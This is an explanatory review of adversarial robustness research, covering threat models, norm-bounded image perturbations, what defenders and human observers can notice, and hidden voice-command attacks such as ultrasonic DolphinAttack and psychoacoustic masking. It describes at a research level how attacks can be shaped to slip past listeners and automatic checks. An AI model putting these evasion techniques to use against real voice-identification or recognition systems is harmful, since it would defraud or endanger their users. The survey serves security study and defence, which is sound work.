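# What the Defender Can Observe in Adversarial Robustness Research

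## Threat models and the defender's view

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep giving correct answers while someone tries to make it fail. Researchers mostly study it by attacking trained models. They design inputs that a model gets wrong and report how often the attack worked. In 2004 the targets were spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks, and the field has grown fast since, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

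Whether an attack succeeds depends partly on how the defender monitors the system, which published success rates often leave out. A recording that fools a bank's voice-identification model may still not get the caller into an account if a clerk is listening, or if a program has flagged the same caller for making four thousand attempts the night before.

### Classifiers, perturbations and norm bounds

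Most of this work targets classifiers, which take an input, such as an image or a sound clip, and assign it one label from a fixed set. The input reaches the model as a list of numbers, *x*. A neural network typically turns that list into one probability per label, and its prediction, *f(x)*, is the label with the highest probability.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer this broad definition because it emphasizes the adversary rather than any special property of the input. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker starts from an ordinary input *x* and changes it slightly. The change is called the perturbation, written δ, and the altered input is *x′* = *x* + δ.

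A toy case shows how to measure one. Take an image of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

*x* = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90)

Suppose a very crude classifier answers "cat" when the second pixel is at least 0.25 brighter than the first, and "dog" otherwise. The difference is 0.30, so the answer is "cat". An attacker now brightens the first pixel by 0.03 and darkens the second by 0.04:

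δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0), which gives *x′* = (0.23, 0.46, 0.70, 0.90)

The difference drops to 0.23 and the answer flips to "dog". The largest change to either pixel, ignoring the sign, was 0.04. This is the L∞ norm of the change. Its Euclidean length, the L2 norm, was √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use both norms, along with L0, which counts the altered pixels (two here).

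A norm bound, written ε, limits that size. The attack above is allowed if the bound on the largest entry is 0.04, but not if it is 0.03. Different norms can give very different sizes for the same change. If an attacker shifts every one of a million numbers by 0.04, the largest entry is still 0.04, but the Euclidean length is 40. Researchers use these norms as rough stand-ins for what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance measure tracks human perception perfectly.

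### The attacker's half of a threat model

A threat model is the set of stated assumptions under which someone claims a system is secure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a defence without a threat model isn't really a scientific claim, because no experiment could contradict it. The paper lists the usual parts of a threat model as the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

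An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is harder because the model has to give the particular wrong answer the attacker picked. In some applications, only one type of error helps the attacker. A malware author, for example, wants the filter to label a malicious program harmless, not a harmless program malicious.

Threat models usually divide attackers by knowledge into white-box attackers, who know the model's internals, and black-box attackers, who can only send inputs and see answers. Vassilev and colleagues add a grey-box range between the two, which includes attackers who know the model's design but not its trained parameters. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. A defence therefore needs testing against an adaptive attacker, who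 designs the attack with that defence in mind. Robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but not vice versa.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit the explanations some models give for their answers, points out that "black-box" mixes two questions: what the attacker knows about the model, and what the deployed system returns. A service can keep its parameters secret and still return with every answer the gradient (a list showing how the output would move if each input number changed a little). The gradient gives an attacker far more information than a label alone.

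Capabilities cover what the attacker may do to the input. They include whether the attacker can set pixel values directly or only put an object in front of a camera, how large the change may be, and how many queries the attacker can send.

Changing any of these assumptions changes the result, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across different threat models or objectives.

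### The half that often goes missing

All three parts describe the attacker. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by type of AI system, stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but not by what the defender can observe. *SHERLOC* (2026) is about inferring an attacker's characteristics from the attacks themselves, but it still defines an attacker by knowledge, capabilities and goals.

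Threat models usually include the defender's view only indirectly, through constraints on the attacker. When Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked a speech-to-text system, their threat model gave the attacker complete knowledge of the model and required the altered recording to sound similar to the original. The obvious reason for that requirement is that somebody might be listening, and the threat model includes no other check. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, argue that audio research in general treated "people can't hear the change" as a proxy for "the attack is hard to detect", and so implicitly assumed a defender who could only listen.

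Gilmer and colleagues describe a case where the attackers' options clearly depend on who is watching. A group of blacklisted people wants to get one member past a face-recognition camera. If guards are also watching, the disguise has to look like a real, mostly uncovered face. Without guards, the attackers can present anything the camera accepts. The model and the attackers' knowledge are the same in both versions.

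An observer, then, is any person or program on the defender's side that sees the input, its traces or its effects. The possibilities run roughly as follows:

- Nobody. The model's answer takes effect with no further check.
- A person who looks or listens, and who may or may not have any reason to be suspicious.
- An automatic check on the single input. A program of this kind that decides whether an input is an attack, separately from the model's main task, is a detector.
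- A log of earlier queries, which can reveal a pattern across inputs that each look harmless.
- A system with a short memory, such as a car whose software can compare the current camera frame with what it recorded a second ago.

### Sound as data

Audio makes the differences between these observers easy to see once a few terms are defined. A waveform records how air pressure at a microphone changes over time. To store it, a converter measures it at regular intervals and rounds each measurement to a whole number. The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second. Telephone-type applications mostly use 8,000 or 16,000 (8 or 16 kHz), according to Travers and colleagues. A recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate.

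In the common 16-bit format, each measurement lies between −32,768 and 32,767, and norm bounds for audio use these units. *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences for speech recognition, describes a maximum change of 500 as fairly perceptible and reports that earlier attacks meant to be inaudible allowed between 100 and 400. Carlini and Wagner instead compare the loudest point of the perturbation with that of the original, in decibels, so a more negative number means a quieter perturbation.

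A spectrogram is a picture of a sound, with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and brightness showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency. A program makes one by cutting the waveform into short overlapping frames and calculating the mix of frequencies in each. One system that Travers and colleagues studied uses 25-millisecond frames, or 400 measurements at 16 kHz, and starts a new frame every 10 milliseconds. Many audio models take the spectrogram as input instead of the waveform. A defender can look for signs of an attack at any step of the pipeline, which is the full sequence from raw signal to answer, and a change too subtle to hear may be obvious in the spectrogram.

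### Success as a conjunction

Call a check by an observer that can expose or stop an attack a control, and let *C* be the set of controls in force. An attack with input *x′* succeeds when two things are true together:

*f(x′)* is an error that the attacker wants, **and** no control in *C* raises an alarm.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives the formal version for a single automatic control. The model may output a label or ⊥, meaning "reject", and the attacker wins only when the output is neither the correct label nor ⊥. The definition above extends this to any number of controls, including human controls and controls that use more than the final input.

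A hypothetical audio clip shows what difference *C* makes. A bank's phone service recognises customers by voice, and an attacker wants to be identified as a particular customer. The attacker records three seconds of their own speech at 16 kHz, giving 48,000 samples with a peak amplitude of 10,000, and adds a perturbation that never exceeds 100, which is 40 decibels below the speech's peak. The attacker computed the perturbation on their own imitation of the bank's model, without contacting the bank. When the attacker plays the clip to the real service, it identifies the speaker as the customer.

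If *C* is empty, the attack succeeds. It also succeeds if a clerk listens to the call, because the clerk hears a person talking with a bit of hiss, like that of a cheap headset, and lets the call through. If a program is added that computes the spectrogram and measures the energy between 7 and 8 kHz, it raises an alarm, because the attacker's hiss is in that band and ordinary phone equipment strongly weakens it, as Travers and colleagues note. The attack now fails, even though the 48,000 numbers and their effect on the model are the same.

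A query log adds nothing when another control has already caught the clip, but it can help if the attacker tries again with the hiss moved down among the frequencies of speech. Such a clip is harder to find, and the imitation model isn't close enough to the real one, so the attacker sends the bank 4,000 trial clips and keeps the changes that move the model's answer closer to the one they want. The final clip gets past the model, the clerk and the spectrogram check, so the attack succeeds if those are the only controls. If the bank also keeps a log, a simple count is enough to flag 4,000 nearly identical clips aimed at one account in one night, even though nothing about the final clip itself reveals the attack.

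For any fixed collection of attack inputs, adding a control can lower the number of successes or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. The same goes for the best attack available, since each control only shrinks the set of inputs that work. So a success rate measured with *C* empty is a ceiling on what the same attacker could achieve against the same model with somebody watching. It gives no hint of how far below the ceiling the real figure lies. (Timing matters too: a log that staff read the next morning may expose a fraudulent transfer without stopping it.)

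Two terms from Travers and colleagues are useful here. An altered input is imperceptible if people cannot tell it from the original, and plausible if a person who knows the application would accept it as genuine, even if it is noisy. Every imperceptible input is also plausible. The hissing clip was plausible but not imperceptible, because anyone who heard both recordings side by side could have told them apart.

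An attack is covert if it passes the human controls but an automatic one would catch it. It is surreptitious if it passes every control, human and automatic. Whether an attack is covert or surreptitious therefore depends on *C*. The second clip was surreptitious when the bank had a clerk and a spectrogram check, but not once the bank also had a log.

### False alarms

Adding controls has a drawback for the defender, because each one also raises alarms about innocent people. An observer's false positive rate is the share of genuine inputs that set off an alarm.

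Nearly every observer raises some false alarms, because genuine inputs vary and some of them look or sound like attacks. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) describes the usual automatic check, in which a program computes a certainty score for each input and accepts the model's answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system refuse more attacks, but also more honest customers who have colds or bad phone lines. A check can avoid false alarms entirely if it tests for a property that no genuine input can violate, but such checks are rare.

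People can also have high false positive rates. Travers and colleagues gave paid online listeners a short training session and asked them to rate clips as normal, abnormal or unsure. The listeners rated randomly chosen genuine clips abnormal 30.04% of the time, and deliberately noisy genuine clips 46.22% of the time. These numbers probably overstate how often a bank clerk would flag a genuine caller, since only six of the thirty clips in the test were genuine and the training had told people what to listen for. Still, a bank could not keep using a control that stopped anything close to a third of honest callers.

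Even a detector with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service takes a million calls a day, ten of them attacks, and a detector catches nine of the ten with a false positive rate of 1%. It will raise about 10,000 alarms, and only nine will be real. False positives also add up across checks. If three checks each flag 1% of genuine calls independently, about 3% of genuine calls will trip at least one. Tramèr's definition of robustness accounts for false positives by counting the rejection of an unaltered input as an error. Without that rule, a detector that rejected every input would score perfectly against attacks.

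## Image classifiers and the rule that changes must be small

The idea that an adversarial example should be a slightly altered copy of an ordinary input began in image research, not as a security rule. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) were testing the assumption that an image classifier that recognises a photograph will also recognise any photograph almost identical to it. The assumption seems safe, since a tiny change to a picture of a bus doesn't turn the bus into something else.

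They picked a wrong label *l* and searched for the smallest change *r* that would make the network give it:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *r* still between 0 and 1.

The smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image is hard to compute exactly, so the researchers approximated it. They found a barely visible change that worked for every image they tried on every network. Random noise did far less damage. On handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time when noise made the digits hardly readable, while much fainter computed changes reduced its accuracy to 0%. The changes had to be small because the experiment only works if the correct answer stays the same, which is guaranteed when nobody can see the change.

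Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a numerical bound. Digital images often store each colour value in 8 bits, which discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not treat two inputs differently if the difference is too small for the camera or file format to record, so the paper limited the largest change to any single value (the L∞ norm).

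They also explained why such small changes add up. A linear model multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With *m* = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the sum rises by about 5.9, even though each value moves by only the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. Their fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to neural networks.

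The storage argument didn't cover all of the paper's experiments. Those on handwritten digits used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, and no sensor would discard a change that large. The justification there was that people can still read the digits, which is a much weaker requirement than people being unable to see the change.

### The person with both pictures

By 2018, many papers presented robustness to small changes as a security property. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty recent papers used roughly the same rules. The attacker receives a random image from the data, may change it by at most ε in some norm, and wins if the model misclassifies the result.

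The observer in these rules is a person who compares the altered image with the original. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), most of the field implicitly assumes such an observer. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, call this person an "inspector", who removes suspicious items before they reach the classifier. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 measured attacks with pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification. Sen and colleagues also acknowledge that in real applications the inspector may never have seen the original.

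### Five rule sets

Gilmer and colleagues proposed starting from the attacker's situation instead. They distinguish five sets of rules, from the tightest to the loosest:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation*: the attacker is stuck with a random starting image and may only make changes that a person cannot detect.
- *Content-preserving perturbation*: the starting image is still random, but any change is fine as long as the content survives. A picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.
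- *Non-suspicious input*: the attacker can build any input at all, provided it looks real to a human.
- *Content-constrained input*: the input has to carry some payload, such as an advertisement in a spam email, and may look as odd as the attacker likes.
- *Unconstrained input*: anything goes.

The changes an attacker can make depend largely on who is looking. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that searches for copyrighted video. The viewers watch closely, but they are on the attacker's side and will put up with cropping, a big border or a film of somebody's television screen, so long as they can follow the fight. If the attacker is uploading intimate pictures to harass someone, the viewers are neutral, but the changes must still preserve the content so that the victim is recognisable.

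At a guarded checkpoint, an attacker must fool a human guard as well as the model. Suppose the attacker has to pass as a particular person on a list of people allowed in. Earlier researchers had fooled face recognition with specially made glasses, but a guard may compare the attacker's face with the photograph that the system brings up. Gilmer and colleagues think an attacker would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which fools both the guard and the model. The disguise may greatly change the attacker's face, but this doesn't matter because the guard never saw the original.

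In the licence plate and cheque examples, a person can check the image after the machine has read it. A driver might add a subtle pattern that makes a traffic camera misread the plate, but the misreading would guarantee that a human reviewer checks the photograph. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would defeat both the camera and the reviewer. An attacker might also alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A bank teller who examines the stored image can still read the true amount, so the bank would probably reverse the payment sooner than it would after an ordinary forgery. In both cases, making the change subtle hurts the attacker because the person who makes the final decision can still read the correct plate or amount.

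With no human present, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition, the attacker can show the camera anything. (The voice assistant case falls between rule sets, depending on whether somebody is in the room.)

As of July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product or service where an attacker would need an indistinguishable change. Subtlety often helps, because it gives the attacker deniability or lets an attack run longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from a different image.

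A later line of work arguably comes closer. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) is about altering photographs so that an image generator can't learn to imitate their subject from a few examples. The "attacker" here is protecting the person in the picture, starts from a fixed image, and wants it to look the same afterward. But some people would probably accept a little visible grain in exchange for protection.

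### Attacks that ignore the rule

Under the usual rules the attacker can also submit an unaltered image and hope the model gets it wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable, because each misclassified some unaltered test images. Many of the defences made such errors more often than an undefended model, so they were easier to attack this way. Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that reports whether a photograph contains a hot dog, found such errors for fun, for example with a granola bar.

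The problem remains large for recent models. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used four classifiers trained to resist changes of up to 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best of them classified 79.7% of unaltered images correctly, and 62.3% under a strong attack within that bound. More than half of its 37.7% error rate under attack (20.3 points) was already present on unaltered images.

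Gilmer and colleagues also tested how well robustness to small changes carries over to larger ones. They took the best available defence for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its stated limit of 0.3 per pixel. One attack altered only background pixels, those more than two steps from any bright part of a stroke, and reduced accuracy to 0%. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model's internals, drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six tries to find an error.

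The defence's designers claimed robustness only up to ε = 0.3, so this result is consistent with their claim. But it suggests that such robustness gives little protection against an uploader who only needs viewers to recognise the picture. Raising ε would not fix this, because a norm bound wide enough to allow the background changes would also allow turning one digit into another.

### What people notice

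Even when an observer has both pictures, norms are a poor measure of how different they look to a person. Norms compare images pixel by pixel, so shifting a whole picture slightly to one side produces a large distance even though a person would hardly notice the shift. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two small images that other researchers had slightly rotated or shifted. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 stored values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

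Small distances can mislead too. Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people and showed different groups different versions of the same images, asking each group what it saw. When the researchers altered about 4% of the pixels in handwritten digits, choosing them to mislead people as well as the model, participants named the original digit only 3% of the time. That amount of change was comparable to what earlier attacks had used. (Sharif and colleagues are careful to add that those earlier attacks may still have been imperceptible, since their designers were not trying to fool people.)

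Sen and colleagues tested whether some other norm might do better. They analysed data from 42 people, who started with a clean photograph and strengthened a change until they could just notice it. Two of the changes each altered 288 red values in a picture of a cat, all by the same amount. Any norm of the usual family gives these two changes the same size at the same strength, so if one of those norms matched perception, people should have noticed both at the same strength. But the median person noticed the change at a strength of 37 out of 255 when the altered values were around the cat's eyes, and at 62 when they were scattered at random. Three alternatives to pixel norms also failed, including a distance based on a neural network's internal representation.

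Later researchers had more success with learned measures of similarity. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), one such measure correlated strongly (0.94) with how people perceived a range of attacks. But these measures are themselves neural networks, and Gilmer and colleagues had already pointed out that using neural networks to test the robustness of neural networks is circular. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) supports this concern by showing that changes too small for people to notice often reversed the measures' judgements.

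How much people see also depends on the task. In the photo-protection study, 26 volunteers compared the original and altered faces side by side. They did no better than chance at 4/255, but picked the altered face 60.8% of the time at 8/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, reports a test in which people judged a mix of altered and clean images one at a time. They knew to look for alterations, yet identified only 42% of the altered images at 16/255, twice the 8/255 bound.

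The same paper compares four attack methods at that bound of 16. People flagged 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All forty images were altered and participants had to choose exactly twenty, so the rates had to average 50% and aren't ordinary detection rates. The ranking still shows that changes within the same ε can differ greatly in visibility.

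Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, dropped both the norm bound and the comparison with the original. They tested six attacks, three that recolour parts of an image and three that rework it with an image generator. They had 346 people rate single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), usually without seeing the original. An attack counted as imperceptible if the average ratings for its images and for real photographs differed by no more than 0.2.

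All six attacks failed that test. But the participants had just practised spotting modified images and were fairly suspicious. In one experiment they gave real photographs an average of only 0.92. Someone scrolling through a social media feed would presumably notice less. Failing the test also hardly matters for an attacker who only has to preserve content.

### The case for small changes

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the 2014 paper and the 2018 critique, disagreed with part of the critique, which includes his objection. His co-authors had argued that a model which errs on a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that volume is usually irrelevant, and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, easy to repeat and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method picks out a set of inputs with zero volume, yet on most undefended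 models an attacker who uses it will very probably get an error.

He also rejected ordinary test error as the yardstick, because a standard test set contains no attackers. His alternative is to estimate how often they will turn up. Suppose a defence adds *a* percentage points of error on ordinary inputs and removes *b* points on attacked ones. It pays off once the attacked share of inputs, *q*, satisfies

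*q* / (1 − *q*) > *a* / *b*.

With a made-up loss of 5 points and gain of 65, the break-even share is 5/70, or about 7.1%. The paper happens to give the same figure for a real defence, which was worth using only if attackers were present at least that often. This calculation is a reasonably good answer to the test set attack, provided the attackers are the kind the defence was built for. If they draw lines across the image instead, the gain, *b*, could be zero or negative.

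Another argument for norm bounds is that they make altered images easier to label. Researchers need the right answer to score a model on an altered image, but they can't ask a person to label millions of them. If the change is small enough, they can copy the label from the original. Goodfellow and colleagues described training on attacked images this way, with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replacing the human. That training cut one digit classifier's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

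Copying an original image's label to its altered version is only right if the bound is tight enough. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes digits altered within a norm bound so that people read a different digit while the model's answer stays the same. When the alterations changed people's answers, models trained to resist small changes agreed with people less often than other models did, apparently because they had learned to ignore changes that affect which digit people see.

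Goodfellow's last argument is that small changes are worth studying as basic research, because they expose shortcomings in neural networks and may lead to techniques that later improve security. According to the critique, the 2014 paper treated the norm-bounded task as a toy problem, in the hope that a solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, the best solutions mostly came from training directly on the metric and did not generalise to other kinds of attack.

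Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on language models, still see value in the toy problem. They describe robustness within a norm bound as a necessary but not sufficient condition, and say it lets researchers compare methods numerically. Calling it necessary makes sense wherever the attacker controls individual pixels, since an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones. But they report that the toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, while much of the field has moved on to language models.

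### The rule in 2026

Image researchers still use norm bounds routinely. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) describes adversarial perturbations as small, often imperceptible and commonly limited by a norm. The usual defence of these bounds has become more modest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that norms model human perception imperfectly but justifies their use because they make the threat model mathematically explicit.

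*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes replacing the single ε with a curve that shows what share of images a model still classifies correctly as the allowed change grows. This removes an arbitrary choice and makes models easier to compare. The curve still measures the size of a change with a norm, so it doesn't show what a guard or a content reviewer would let through.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies the reverse failure, where an image changes so much that a person would no longer recognise the original, yet the model's answer stays the same. According to the paper, it is an open question whether robustness to small changes helps against this. In related work, Reznik and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained to resist small changes categorise pictures as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of their four robust classifiers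 confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched individual people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

The 50% figure is less bad than it sounds, because the two classifiers gave opposite answers on every picture and people had to pick one of them, so the average across classifiers had to be about half. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. On average, these models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

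## Voice assistants with a person in the room

A voice assistant acts on speech that reaches its microphone, whatever its source. An attacker could play a command through a television, an online video or a loudspeaker in a lift, and the assistant might order goods or open a web page that carries malware. An owner who overhears the command can cancel it, but this is the only safeguard in this scenario and a fairly weak one, because the owner is busy with something else and has little reason to expect an attack.

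Researchers have tried to get commands past the person in the room in four ways. They garbled commands until people couldn't understand them, added quiet changes to ordinary recordings, shaped those changes so that louder sounds cover them, and moved the command to frequencies above human hearing. Many also ran listening tests. The results look contradictory because the researchers asked listeners different questions.

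### Commands that sound like noise

In a black-box attack described in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues took a recorded command and removed what a speech recogniser doesn't need. Recognisers typically calculate a short list of features for each frame of sound and discard the rest. The researchers calculated such features, rebuilt a sound from them, and added noise. The result lacked much of what people rely on to understand speech. They kept more detail if a phone no longer recognised the command, and less if a person could still understand it.

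The researchers played three commands to two phones from about three metres away, over background noise. Online workers transcribed normal and garbled versions, and no worker heard both versions of the same command. The table gives the share of correct results.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, garbled | People, normal | People, garbled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
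| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The third command failed as a hidden command because people understood it better than the phones did. The researchers had judged the clip unintelligible, and they suspect that knowing or expecting a phrase changes what people hear. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) withhold the text of their own garbled clips because listeners can understand the clips as soon as they know the text.

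A second attack, on the open-source recogniser CMU Sphinx, was white-box. Normal speech might spend a dozen frames on each speech sound, but the attack aimed for four. This shortening makes speech harder for people to understand but affects the recogniser fairly little. Only one of 377 transcriptions by human listeners captured a command's meaning, compared with 74% for normal speech. Sphinx recognised one of these commands in 82 of 100 plays, from half a metre away in a room with almost no background noise. Computing that command took 32 hours.

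The workers knew that the clips contained speech, could replay them, and earned a bonus for correct answers. An owner who hears a command once would probably understand even less. In another test, the researchers placed a garbled command between two normal ones, and only 24% of workers tried to transcribe it.

But none of these tests measured whether a burst of noise from the television would attract someone's attention. *Hidden Voice Commands* describes the second type of command as similar to white noise, and *DolphinAttack* (2017) objects that garbled commands are still audible and conspicuous.

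### Ultrasound

*DolphinAttack* avoids this problem by moving the command above 20 kHz, where people can't hear it. The attack relies on a flaw in microphones. Let *m* be the waveform of the command. The attacker uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone with frequency ω, and plays

*s* = (1 + *m*) cos ω*t*.

If the tone is high enough, all of this signal is ultrasonic. A perfect microphone would reproduce *s* exactly, and the device could filter it out. Real microphones distort sound slightly, which adds a small multiple of *s*² to the output:

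*s*² = ½ + *m* + ½*m*² + terms at ultrasonic frequencies.

The command *m* reappears at ordinary speech frequencies only as an electrical signal inside the device, so a listener in the room has nothing to notice until the assistant responds.

The attack's main drawback is that it depends on the hardware. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* that the attacker has to tailor the signal to a specific microphone, using recordings made with it, and that the result may differ on another microphone model.

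### Small changes and masking

The other two approaches hide a command inside a recording that the listener has no reason to question. Carlini and Wagner took 100 speech clips and chose ten false transcriptions for each. Their attack made DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, produce the chosen text every time. On average, the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the original clip, so its peak amplitude was about 3% of the clip's.

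They compare this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room, and suggest that a small enough change will be imperceptible. But people can hear that noise when nobody is talking. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, note that a limit on the largest change spreads the perturbation consistently throughout the clip. It therefore continues through the pauses between words, when no speech covers it.

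Both Schönherr's and Qin's groups replaced the loudness limit with a model of hearing. It uses masking, an effect in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression uses the same effect to decide which parts of a recording it can discard. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Start with the hearing threshold in silence, which is the level a sound must reach before people can hear it. The threshold is much higher for very low and very high frequencies.
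2. Raise the threshold around each loud sound. A loud tone at 1 kHz can hide a moderately loud one at 1.1 kHz, but does little to hide one at 8 kHz.
3. Repeat this for every short stretch of the recording, because speech changes quickly. Qin and colleagues used overlapping windows of 128 milliseconds. The result is a threshold θ(*k*) for each frequency *k* in each window.
4. Calculate the perturbation's own level, *p*(*k*), and penalise only the part above the threshold.

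The attacker then searches for a perturbation that minimises

(distance from the chosen transcription) + α × (average over *k* of max(*p*(*k*) − θ(*k*), 0)).

Suppose a vowel raises the threshold to 45 decibels at 1.1 kHz, while the threshold at 5 kHz is only 12 decibels. A perturbation component of 40 decibels at 1.1 kHz incurs no penalty because the vowel masks it. A quieter component of 18 decibels at 5 kHz incurs a penalty of 6, the amount by which it exceeds the threshold.

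Qin and colleagues first found a small perturbation that worked, then removed the limit on its size and used the penalty to reshape it. They increased the penalty's weight, α, when the attack still succeeded and reduced it when the attack kept failing.

Staying below the threshold makes the attack harder. Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit, and measured the word error rate against the attacker's intended text. This rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in that text, so it can exceed 100%. After 500 rounds of optimisation on speech clips, it was 2% with no hearing model, 36% when the perturbation could exceed the threshold by 20 decibels, and 138% when it could not exceed the threshold at all. More rounds let most of the strictest attacks succeed too, but each round can add some noise.

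### What the listeners had to decide

Schönherr and colleagues tested listeners wearing headphones in a soundproofed room. In the first test, 22 people transcribed original and attacked clips with almost identical word error rates (12.59% and 12.61%), and nobody could make out the hidden text. In the second, 30 people rated the quality of several versions of a recording, with the original available for comparison. The researchers excluded three people for unreliable ratings. The rest usually rated the original higher than the attacked versions, though the ratings were nearly tied for one birdsong recording.

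Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, excluded three, and gave each person one of three tests. Listeners wore headphones and could replay the clips.

| Question | No attack | Masked attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any background noise? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of these two clips sounds more natural? (chose the original) | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |
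| Are these two clips identical? (yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

When listeners heard a single clip without the original, the masked attack's result was not statistically distinguishable from that of clean speech, though the test was not very large and a small difference could still exist. When they could compare the attack directly with the original, they preferred the original 66% of the time. The single-clip result is much more relevant to a person in a room with an assistant, who has no original to compare.

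*SirenAttack* (2019) shows that how stealthy an attack appears depends on what listeners are asked. Online listeners correctly recognised 93.5% of clean clips and 92% of attacked ones, and never reported the attacker's word. However, 38.5% of participants found the attacked clips a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy. The paper concludes that the attack is stealthy, which seems right if stealth means that people don't hear the command, but is much less clear if it means that they don't hear anything odd.

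Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, got a less favourable result for masking. They played single clips to 25 colleagues and friends, who judged 82% of originals to be clean, compared with 36% of masked attacks and 14% of attacks that only limited the perturbation's size. When listeners compared a masked clip with its original, they called the two identical 44% of the time, but when asked which was the original, they picked correctly 80% of the time.

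Differences in the attacks and recognisers may partly explain why masking did so much better in Qin's single-clip test, but the wording of the listeners' task probably mattered too. Qin's listeners looked for background noise and didn't know the purpose of the study, while Ettenhofer's looked for "unusual noise, artifacts, manipulations", a phrase that encourages suspicion. The survey's audio player also showed a small picture of each waveform, which may have given some listeners an extra clue.

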